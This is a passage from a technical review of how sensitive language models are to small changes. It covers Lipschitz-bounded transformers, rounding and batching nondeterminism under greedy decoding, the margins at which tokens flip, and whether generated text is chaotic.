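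### Transformers trained to have a small constant

A developer can also constrain the model during training instead of trying to bound it afterwards. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector and enforced the limit after every training step. They removed normalization and replaced the usual residual connection with a weighted average,

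x_new = ((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) F(x)

where N is the number of layers. If F has a constant of 1, so does the average, and adding layers no longer raises the bound. They also rescaled attention so that its constant is at most 1 as long as its inputs stay within a standard size.

To calculate the overall bound, they first worked out how large the vectors could get at each layer, since the bound for attention depends on it. They then updated the running bound L at each step to

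L_new = (1 − α) L + α L L_F

where L_F is the bound for F and α is its weight in the average. When L_F is well above 1, the bound again grows exponentially with depth.

The method worked well on a small scale. A three-layer model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60 per cent of held-out tokens correctly. Its loss (the average negative log probability of the correct token) was 1.29, better than a published baseline's 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be well tuned.

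They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. The table compares some of these models with an unconstrained baseline and with LipsFormer, an earlier design that changes the architecture but doesn't constrain the weights during training.

| Model | Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Tokens predicted correctly | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
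| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained, four times the training data | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than the baseline. Its loss is 5.05, against 3.28, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens instead of 27. The tight limit on the weights seems to cause most of this gap, since the same architecture with a limit of 8 and the same amount of data comes within three percentage points of the baseline. But relaxing the limit from 1 to 8 raises the bound by 109 orders of magnitude. With a limit of 16, the two matrices of a single feed-forward network already allow a stretch of about 227.

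Later work has not closed this gap for language models. *Musec* (2026) reports that the largest stretch of the weight matrices reached 300 to 400 when NanoGPT-Medium was trained with the Muon optimizer, but stayed below 10 with a method that clips the updates. The method was meant to stabilize training, and even two matrices with a stretch of 10 can give a feed-forward network a bound of about 100.

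In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1, but they left out attention because its constant is hard to control. Their models mix information by shifting some of each position's values to neighbouring positions, which can't enlarge the difference between two inputs. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review published in October 2026, Brau, Piras and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional image models.

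### Why a finite constant need not keep the answer fixed

Even a small constant may say little about rewording, because changing one token is a large jump. Brau and colleagues give the condition under which the highest-scoring option must stay the same. With ordinary straight-line distance, the input has to move by less than

m / (√2 L)

where m is the logit margin and L is the constant of the function that computes the scores. If the margin is 1 and L is 10, this distance is about 0.07. Now replace one token with another, and suppose that their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The distance between them is √2, which is 20 times too far. The guarantee would cover this substitution only if the margin were above 20, in which case the top token would be at least 485 million times as probable as any other at temperature 1.

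Synonyms may have more similar vectors, but the inequality doesn't fit some rewordings. An extra space can add a token, leaving two token lists of different lengths with no obvious distance between them. Brau and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by measuring distance as the number of edits, which belongs with proofs about specific prompts.

A small constant can also be an artefact of scale. Dividing a model's logits by L gives it a constant of at most 1, but also divides the margins by L. The ranking of tokens is unchanged, so greedy decoding produces the same text and is just as sensitive to the prompt. We can't compare the robustness of two models by their constants without also knowing their margins.

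### Why a huge bound does not show that changes grow

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is a worst case, and actual growth in that model may be far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the model's largest internal value across 393,000 tokens was 160, which suggests it operates far from the worst case. This evidence is indirect, because a function can have small outputs and still be steep. Perturbing the model and measuring the result is more direct. Jaca and colleagues did this with a different model and found that small perturbations levelled off through the middle layers.

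However, a large bound can reflect real sensitivity to deliberately chosen perturbations. Brau and colleagues show that ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, recognizes one picture with a margin of 10.2 but loses all of that margin when the picture moves by about 0.07 in the worst direction. The average slope along that path is about 146, but a random perturbation would be very unlikely to follow it. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple image classifiers, both about 45 per cent accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The one with the lower bound withstood larger deliberate perturbations. So lowering the bound can make a model more robust, even though the bound is a poor estimate of how sensitive the model is to a typical change.

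### What the constant implies about chaos

A finite constant L limits how much a single pass can stretch the difference between two inputs. It also limits how fast differences can grow when the function runs repeatedly on its own output, because the Lyapunov exponent can't exceed ln L. If L is below 1, every difference shrinks and chaos is impossible, but a function with L above 1 may or may not be chaotic. The logistic map with its parameter set to 4 has a constant of 4 and is chaotic, with an exponent of 0.693 against a limit of 1.386. When the parameter is 3.83, the constant is also 3.83, yet the map settles into its three-value cycle.

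The same is true of a language model in a loop. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed a model the probability-weighted average of its next-token vectors instead of a single chosen token. The loop stays within a bounded region where its derivative is also bounded, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant there. Even so, it is chaotic at some settings and repeats at others.

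Ordinary generation differs from that loop because the program has to choose one token. Brau and colleagues note that picking the highest score is discontinuous, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, however smooth the scores are. When two tokens are tied, an arbitrarily small change in their scores can switch which one is chosen, and the next pass then starts from a quite different vector.

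## How rounding errors change the choice of a token

People often assume that with greedy decoding, usually selected by setting the temperature to zero, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In practice it often doesn't, because a server can change the order of its additions, and with it the rounding, from one request to the next. Where two tokens are nearly tied, the slight difference in scores can decide which one the program picks. (Users can't always choose temperature zero anyway. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's R1 accepts it and ignores it.)

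### Why the order of addition varies

In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives this example and a less extreme one, in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders gives 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct total of zero.

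Most language models run on GPUs, chips that spread a long sum over many cores. Adding the partial sums in whatever order the cores finish could make every run round differently, but the routines that generate text avoid this, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical bits each time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation to the order of addition, a common explanation that Thinking Machines Lab disputes.

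The variation comes from the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When a batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and adds the parts at the end. The two methods round differently, but both are deterministic, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same outputs twice. However, each user controls only one of those requests, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is.

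The effect can depend on details such as sequence length and graphics software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran sequences through a small Qwen model, first alone and then in batches of 16. Batching altered the logit margin in 54 per cent of predictions with sequences of 384 tokens, but in none with sequences of 512 tokens, so a test at only the longer length would have missed the effect. They also found no differences on Apple's graphics software, which suggests that the problem comes from how programmers write the routines and isn't an unavoidable result of rounding.

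### How much the texts and answers differ

Thinking Machines Lab gave the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

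That first split is harmless because both versions are true, but rounding can also change whether an answer is right. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that varying only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of the number format. BF16, FP16 and FP32 are common formats that store the digits after the leading 1 in 7, 10 and 23 bits respectively, so BF16 is the coarsest. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviations across these configurations for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Unlike Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers.

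| Model | Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy, percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Answer length, tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy, percentage points | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Answer length, tokens | 211 | 48 | 0 |

The 9-point figure that people usually quote is partly due to the test's small size. With 30 problems, one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a much larger set, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point in BF16, but the text of over 90 per cent of its responses differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

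Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays almost the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 GSM8K problems in both BF16 and FP16, using the same hardware. Accuracy was 27 per cent in BF16 and 28 per cent in FP16, but the model solved nine problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16.

### Which choices rounding can change

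Du and colleagues state the exact condition for a different token to win. Let z(v) be the score of token v in one run, v₁ the token with the highest score, and Δz(v) the amount by which v's score differs in another run. Leaving exact ties aside, the choice changes if and only if some other token v satisfies

Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v)

A token can overtake the top-scoring token only if it gains more on it than the original gap between their scores. If no score moves by more than 0.01, no token can overcome a gap of more than 0.02.

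Whether rounding changes the top token depends on how large the rounding differences are compared with typical margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured both for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, running in FP16. Across 32,640 predictions, moving a sequence from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed the margin by at most 0.086. The top token changed in 62 predictions (0.19 per cent), all of which had margins below 0.05 before the move. Only 4.3 per cent of all predictions had margins that small, while 68 per cent had margins of at least 0.5. Running each sequence alone a second time changed nothing, so the changes came from batching.

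The size of the rounding differences closely follows the precision of the number format. The smallest non-zero change in the margin was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are 2³ and 2¹³, as expected for formats that differ by 3 and 13 bits of precision. In this comparison, the top token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32.

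Near ties would produce roughly this pattern. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which studies the similar errors that compressing a model introduces, derives the share of changed tokens for small random noise as approximately

ρ(0) σ / √π

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score and ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero, a measure of how common near ties are. By this formula, eight times as much noise should change about eight times as many tokens. The count in BF16 was about seven times the count in FP16.

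Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a near tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" was at 46.65 per cent and "know" at 46.64. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit margin of 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could account for the change.

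Du and colleagues found that 59 of 100 GSM8K texts from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, differed between BF16 and FP16. In 30 of the 59, the top two tokens had identical BF16 scores at the point where the texts first differed. In the other 29, the margin between the top two scores was above 0.001, compared with a median of about 5.9 at comparable points in texts that agreed. Du and colleagues treat margins above 0.001 as decisive and attribute these 29 differences to errors that had built up earlier in the calculation. But neighbouring BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so two scores in that range can differ by the smallest possible amount and still have a margin above 0.001. Some of the 29 may therefore have been near ties.

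There is also evidence that near ties don't explain every case. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five models with a deterministic reference. In four of the models, every token change was a swap among the top three candidates. In the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about 10 per cent of the changes involved a token from outside the top 50, so those changes can hardly have been near ties. Something must occasionally move that model's scores much further than last-digit rounding would.

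In all five models, batching changed between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of tokens, counting only tokens up to the first difference in each text. That is enough to affect most long answers. If each token had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of changing, only about 8 per cent of 500-token texts would be unchanged. This helps explain why reasoning models, which write out long working, vary so much more.

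Rounding thus acts much like sampling at a very low temperature, which also rarely picks a token that is far behind. At temperature 0.02, a margin of 0.5 makes the runner-up about 10⁻¹¹ times as likely as the leader. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes summarizing a system's rounding noise by the temperature at which an ideal system would vary as much. This summary is convenient but imperfect, because rounding doesn't make a fresh random draw for each token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly the same error statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the software was switching between a few fixed orders of addition.

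### What it costs to make runs repeatable

Batch-invariant computation adds the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. With this method, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts were identical, but processing was slower. A server handling 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention routine.

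The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which adding one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut its throughput by 56 per cent. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may explain why operators mostly reserved deterministic generation for debugging and verification.

By November 2026, the extra running time needed for deterministic output had fallen sharply. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because software chooses between them according to the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values on which this choice depends. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, whereas the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the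 shape of the batch constant instead, and adds 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to the running time.

Other methods target the near ties. Chu and colleagues recalculate a prediction with a deterministic routine only when its margin is small. For Llama-3.1-8B this meant rechecking 18.6 per cent of tokens, and every text then matched the reference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to leave wider margins, which cut the share of changed texts from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. More precise arithmetic also helps, though FP32 needs about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory by a third by storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before use, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of texts then differed. Repeatable runs make a test easier to reproduce but don't make a model less sensitive to a reworded prompt.

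### Plateaus, jumps and fragmented boundaries

The strongest claims that rounding makes language models chaotic come from experiments with far smaller perturbations. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) added a perturbation of length ε to the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They then measured how far this moved the final vector, from which the model computes its scores, and divided that distance by ε.

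They describe three regimes. In the stable regime, the perturbation is so small that rounding removes it, and the final vector stays identical to the last bit. In what they call the chaotic regime, where perturbations are larger, the final vector changes, but rounding errors determine by how much, and the direction of the perturbation hardly matters. In the signal-dominated regime, where perturbations are larger still and which includes those of about 0.1, the response depends on direction, broadly as the Jacobian predicts. In FP32, the largest perturbation that left Llama's final vector unchanged was around 10⁻¹⁰ in all 4,096 directions tested, even though the Jacobian's stretching factors ranged from 615 to almost zero.

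When Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in steps smaller than the usual gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers, the output stayed constant for long stretches and then jumped. The median rate of change between steps was zero, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Each mean is dominated by a few small jumps divided by even smaller steps. For example, if the final vector jumps by 0.0001 when the input moves by 10⁻¹⁰, the rate of change is a million. If the input moves by only 10⁻¹², the same jump gives a rate of 100 million.

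The next table compares the largest movement of the final vector with the logit margin in the same experiments. TruthfulQA contains general-knowledge questions and AdvBench contains harmful requests.

| Model and prompts | Largest movement of the final vector | Mean margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.0146 | 0.5351 | 0.5035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0.0001 | 0.6175 | 0.6175 |
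| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 0.0003 | 0.9767 | 0.9767 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 0.0003 | 0.6196 | 0.6196 |

The movement of the final vector can't be compared directly with the margins, because the model multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights to get the logits. If w₁ and w₂ are the rows of that matrix for the top two tokens, a movement Δh changes the margin by (w₁ − w₂) · Δh. For a movement of 0.0001 to close a margin of 0.6175, those rows would have to be about 6,000 apart. The margins are more direct evidence. In three of the four sets the smallest margin equals the mean to four decimal places, and in the fourth it is only 6 per cent lower. On typical prompts, then, these perturbations did not come close to changing the token.

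Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", for which one token would normally have a clear lead, and altered its vectors until the top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then mapped which token scored highest around that point, on a grid extending 10⁻⁸ in each direction with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰. The map had 861 separate regions, and about 16 per cent of neighbouring cells had different winners. An exact, smooth calculation would normally divide so small a square into two regions, separated by a nearly straight line.

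When tokens are this close to a tie, knowing which one wins at one point barely helps predict which wins right next to it. But the experimenters chose the point because it was nearly tied, so the maps don't show how often ordinary prompts lead to such near-ties.

### Irregular jumps are not exponential growth

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that the chaotic dynamics of deep networks amplify rounding noise exponentially. They offer no measurements of their own, and part of the support they cite is Schoenholz and colleagues' theory of untrained networks, which doesn't carry over to trained transformers.

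Chu and colleagues tested something close to this by tracking the vectors that a model keeps in memory as it writes. Before the first changed token, the difference between the batched run and the reference run stayed level, with a median trend of no more than 0.007 per token in either direction. It should have grown over that stretch if rounding differences grew exponentially from token to token. At the first changed token, the difference jumped about fortyfold in Llama-3.1-8B, because from there the two runs were processing different text.

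A test by Islam and colleagues also suggests that the irregularity within a single prediction comes from the arithmetic. In one measurement, the model stretched a perturbation by a factor of more than 900, although the maximum implied by the Jacobian is 615. When they averaged 100 runs with tiny random shifts, the estimate settled near 600. Without rounding, then, the function is smooth, and its stretch is large but finite. With greater precision, the plateaus and jumps occur at smaller scales.

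The Lyapunov exponent describes how a difference grows or shrinks in the limit where its initial size goes to zero. In the rounded calculation, a small enough difference disappears, so there is no exponential growth in that limit. The behaviour is closer to the stable chaos that Politi and Torcini review, in which infinitesimal differences die out while larger ones can spread. The salt-and-pepper maps can fairly be called chaotic in the everyday sense, but they aren't evidence of a positive Lyapunov exponent.

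Rounding differences can grow exponentially when a program feeds a model's continuous output back in as its next input. Jones found that changing only the batch layout altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops of this kind, but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Ordinary generation feeds back a single token, so apart from small differences left in memory, a rounding error affects later text only if it first changes which token is chosen. In most of the cases researchers have measured, the choice changed only when the top tokens were nearly tied.

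## How one different token changes the rest of the text

Once two runs choose different tokens, they continue different texts. The model reads the new token before every later prediction, so a difference in the last digits of some scores has become a difference in words. Jaca and colleagues followed this process from the start in the paper where they measured perturbations layer by layer.

### A long wait and then a jump

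They again used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, this time to write whole answers with greedy decoding. The prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. For each run, they added a random perturbation of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's vectors, so the runs started from nearly identical inputs. They then compared pairs of runs token by token, using the cosine distance between the last layer's vectors (0 if two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles).

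In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two texts began identically. While they matched, the perturbation affected only the internal vectors, and the distance between the two runs' vectors sometimes shrank. When the texts first differed by a token, the distance jumped and soon levelled off. The other pairs followed less regular patterns.

Jaca and colleagues tried to fit an exponential curve to the growth in each pair's distance, from the first token until it levelled off. The fits were generally poor because the distance didn't rise smoothly. They concede that the discreteness of tokens "prevents a robust global estimate of the maximal Lyapunov exponent". Instead they propose the first-divergence time, the number of tokens written before two nearly identical runs choose different tokens. A shorter time means a more sensitive model.

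First-divergence time is easy to measure, but it doesn't show why the runs diverge. One possibility is that the hidden difference grows exponentially until it can overturn an ordinary logit margin. The time would then be (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), and shrinking the perturbation tenfold would delay the split by a fixed number of tokens, about 46 at a growth rate λ of 0.05 per token. Alternatively, the difference may stay roughly the same size until the text happens to reach a near tie between candidate tokens. The chance of a split at each token would then be proportional to the difference, so shrinking the perturbation tenfold would make the average wait ten times as long, say 2,000 tokens instead of 200.

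Jaca and colleagues used perturbations between 0.00025 and 0.0005 for these runs and don't report how the time to first divergence varied with perturbation size. They did find that these times were widely spread. A small, constant chance of a split at each token would produce that spread, but uneven growth could too. Chu and colleagues found that rounding differences stayed level until the first changed token, which also favours near ties as the explanation.

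### Limiting how far back the model can look

Only attention carries information from one token to later ones, so Jaca and colleagues limited attention to the latest w tokens and measured the first-divergence time again. When w was 1, a perturbation could not affect later tokens, and the runs never diverged. When w was above 1, the runs diverged almost at once with very small windows, stayed together for the whole test with intermediate windows, and diverged after a delay with large ones.

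The proposed explanation for the stable middle range is that the prompt leaves the window. If both runs write the same tokens until the window contains nothing else, they continue from the same text. A token's vector can still carry traces of tokens that have left the window, but in a model with L layers and a window of w tokens, those traces reach back at most L(w − 1) tokens. With 28 layers and a window of 11, that is 280 tokens. If the runs still agree 280 tokens after the prompt, then in exact arithmetic no hidden difference remains and they will agree forever.

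In a model with a restricted window, a hidden difference either changes a token before it leaves the window or disappears completely. In the logistic map, by contrast, two nearby orbits almost never merge. When the window is large enough to include the prompt, the perturbation survives only because the altered prompt vectors stay in memory and attention reads them again at every step. The perturbation then acts more like a slightly different rule than a shifted starting point. The test is good evidence that attention carries the perturbation forward, but it doesn't show that the perturbation grows.

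### How strong the case for chaos is

Jaca and colleagues interpret their model as operating near the edge of chaos. Besides the jumps, they rely on recurrence plots, which mark every pair of moments at which a single run's vectors nearly coincide. In the late layers these plots contain many short diagonal lines, meaning that the run briefly resembles an earlier stretch of itself and then departs from it. Lorenz's simplified weather model, a classic chaotic system, produces similar lines. But most prose also returns to earlier subjects and phrases. A useful control would be to feed the model human-written text, which it played no part in producing. If the same lines appeared, they would reflect the structure of prose and not chaos in the generating loop. The paper also estimates a low dimension for the late-layer vectors, but compares it with random vectors, so this result could also reflect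 the structure of prose.

The perturbations are also close to the size of rounding errors. Jaca and colleagues write that a perturbation has to exceed the noise floor of FP16 arithmetic, which they put at about 0.0005, but the ones they chose were smaller. By their definition, a perturbation of 0.0004 is the combined length of the changes to all the prompt's vectors. A 50-token prompt has 76,800 numbers in this model, so each would typically change by about 1.4 millionths. FP16 can register a change that small in numbers below about 0.004 but mostly rounds it away in larger ones. They reply, in effect, that the response across layers was still proportional to the perturbation at the sizes they used. Even so, rounding may have determined which runs diverged and when. If it did, the results are weak evidence about the limit of infinitely small differences that a Lyapunov exponent requires.

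The generation results also come almost entirely from one small model, though the window test gave similar results on a second. They show that a tiny change can lead to a different text after a long delay, which is unsurprising because rounding errors can do the same, but they don't establish exponential growth.

### Why greedy decoding must eventually repeat

A stricter objection applies however good the measurements are. Pakniyat (2026) proves that greedy decoding over a fixed window always ends in a cycle, for the same reason that a finite cellular automaton does. Once the window is full, the program drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and the window holds three. There are eight possible full windows, so one of them must recur within eight steps, and the text repeats from there.

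The same argument works for any finite vocabulary and window, provided that the program breaks ties consistently and the arithmetic doesn't vary. Jaca and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and they gave it a window of 3,096, which allows about 10^16,042 full windows. Because that number is finite, the text can't meet the condition that a chaotic orbit never settles into repetition. The definition of the Lyapunov exponent also uses a limit in which the initial difference shrinks to zero, but two different texts must differ by at least one token. Most answers end after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, so they have no long-run behaviour to classify.

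Having finitely many states can't fully explain why models sometimes fall into loops, though Pakniyat presents looping as a direct consequence of it. A guarantee that the text will repeat within 10^16,042 steps gives no reason to expect it to repeat within a thousand. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, attribute looping largely to errors in what the model has learned. They found that reasoning models often loop under greedy decoding or at low temperature, that larger models loop less, and that models trained to imitate a stronger teacher model loop a lot even when the teacher rarely does. Jaca and colleagues' model was trained by this kind of imitation, and they ran it with greedy decoding, so it would be useful to know how many of their runs ended in loops.

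At temperatures above zero, random draws can always break a cycle. The model is then a Markov chain, a system in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that, with a finite window, this chain has a stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies for the possible windows that stays the same as generation continues. This distribution resembles the logistic map's stable histogram, but it isn't evidence of chaos, because the irregularity here comes from the random draws.

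### What computer simulations of chaos show

The obvious reply is that every computer simulation of chaos is finite too, and we still call the logistic map chaotic even though a computer's version of it repeats. A computer can store only so many values between 0 and 1, so a program that repeatedly applies the logistic map, 4x(1−x), must end in a cycle. In one example in *Periodicity of chaotic trajectories in realizations of finite computer precisions*, the orbit enters a cycle of 103 values after 15 steps. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) reports that the longest cycle of the chaotic map it studies grows roughly as the square root of the number of available values. Single precision has about a billion values between 0 and 1, which suggests a longest cycle of tens of thousands of steps.

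Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, show how far a chaotic map computed at finite precision can depart from the exact one. They tracked every single-precision number between 0 and 1 under several chaotic maps. After 100 steps of the logistic map, fewer than a million of the billion or so values were still reachable, because rounding had merged orbits that should have stayed separate. A map that doubles x and keeps the fractional part is chaotic for real numbers, but on the computer every starting value had reached zero after 149 steps. Long-run averages also drifted from the true ones, so a longer simulation could give a worse estimate than a shorter one.

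These results weaken the objection about repetition but also reveal a difference between simulations and text. When people call a simulation chaotic, they mean that it approximates a chaotic continuous system. With more precision, the simulation stays close to that system for longer. Text doesn't approximate any continuous system, and nobody can refine a vocabulary until the gap between "cat" and "dog" approaches zero.

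The context window, however, can grow. *Discrete Chaos* asks whether finite systems in general become chaotic in the limit of infinite size. It describes views ranging from the "fundamentalist" one, that a finite system can't even be approximately chaotic, to the "liberal" one, that it is enough for the cycles to lengthen exponentially as the system grows. Politi and Torcini use a similar test to separate chaotic cellular automata from orderly ones. A language model would pass the liberal test if the time before its greedy text repeats grew exponentially with the window. If the square-root rule held for the model above, it could write about 10^8,021 tokens before repeating. The loops that Pipis and colleagues describe are far shorter, so the model fails the test at least in those runs.

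### Measuring how differences spread in a discrete system

Discrete systems also have their own measures of sensitivity. To test a cellular automaton, researchers change one cell in one of two identical copies and measure how fast the region of differing cells widens. Politi and Torcini note that people in that field call this speed a "Lyapunov exponent" and treat a positive value as evidence of chaos. *Emergence of chaotic behaviour in linearly stable systems* points out that the effect of flipping a single cell can spread and cause irregular behaviour, even though infinitely small differences don't exist in these systems.

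The measure doesn't transfer neatly to text, because a changed token can't affect earlier ones and the region it can affect grows by exactly one token per step in any model. *Discrete Dynamical Systems Embedded in Cantor Sets* takes another approach for discrete systems generally, defining a distance between sequences and calculating an exponent from it, though it acknowledges that there is no agreement on what chaos means for such systems. The choice of distance can determine the answer in advance. For example, suppose two texts are 2⁻ᵏ apart if their next k tokens agree and the one after that differs. Each step brings the difference one token nearer and so doubles the distance. The exponent is then ln 2 for any two texts that eventually differ, however the texts were produced.

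The finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large*, introduced for turbulence, is more informative. It measures how fast a difference grows when it already has some definite size δ:

λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨T(δ)⟩

where ⟨T(δ)⟩ is the average time the difference takes to grow from δ to rδ, for some fixed factor r such as 2. As δ shrinks to zero, this becomes the ordinary exponent. At larger sizes, as Valadão and colleagues warn, the result can depend on how one measures distance.

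In Jaca and colleagues' typical runs, the growth rate is about zero or negative while the difference is too small to change a token, and very large when a token changes. Chu and colleagues saw a fortyfold jump at that moment in one model, which is a growth rate of about 3.7 (ln 40) for that step. This is the pattern of stable chaos, though the term would fully apply only if the irregular stretch before repetition also lengthened exponentially with the size of the system. Because almost all the growth happens at one token, the average growth rate over a whole run would be misleading.

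### Different words and different answers

Two texts can differ in most of their words and still mean the same thing, and token-by-token distances are especially likely to exaggerate the difference. If one run produces "very large" where the other produces "large", and the rest is identical, every later word is shifted by one place and gets compared with a different word. Jaca and colleagues also used measures that allow for such shifts. When they compared the meanings of whole sentences, using a separate program that turns each sentence into a vector, the runs separated more gradually, and on several measures the distances were much smaller. Their prompts had no single correct answer, so these experiments can't show how often a changed token makes an answer wrong.

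Some tokens redirect all the text after them. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a model working out who the British head of state is. If it writes that the current year is 2021, it should name a different monarch than if it writes 2024. A story that opens with Billy waking up in a hotel will likewise differ from one in which he wakes up in a spaceship.

Near ties often matter much less. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that at many positions where a model is uncertain, it is choosing between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's". Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't identify the tokens that matter. The paper identifies those tokens by substituting each plausible alternative, generating several continuations from it, and checking whether the outcome changes. First-divergence time records only when the words first differ, so it treats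 "company's" and the spaceship alike. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that rounding changed most of a reasoning model's texts on MATH500 but barely changed its accuracy.

### Loops that converge

Differences don't always persist. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two versions rather than move steadily further from the original. A sentence about the filibuster switched between "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection", with the rest of the wording changing to match.

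To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each paraphrase Tᵢ with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here M is the number of texts, the sum runs from the third text to the last, and d is the share of the text one would have to edit to turn one version into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect two-step cycle. On English sentences, for example, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86, so versions two steps apart were close but not identical.

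The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched randomly among four prompts or alternated among four models. It also persisted at higher temperatures, until the text became nonsense. When they edited 5 per cent of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms reduced the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around reduced it to 0.62. So in this loop, a small change that preserves meaning mostly fades, whereas under sensitive dependence it would grow. Part of this stability comes from the procedure, which kept the most probable of ten paraphrases at each round. Choosing among them at random weakened the cycle.

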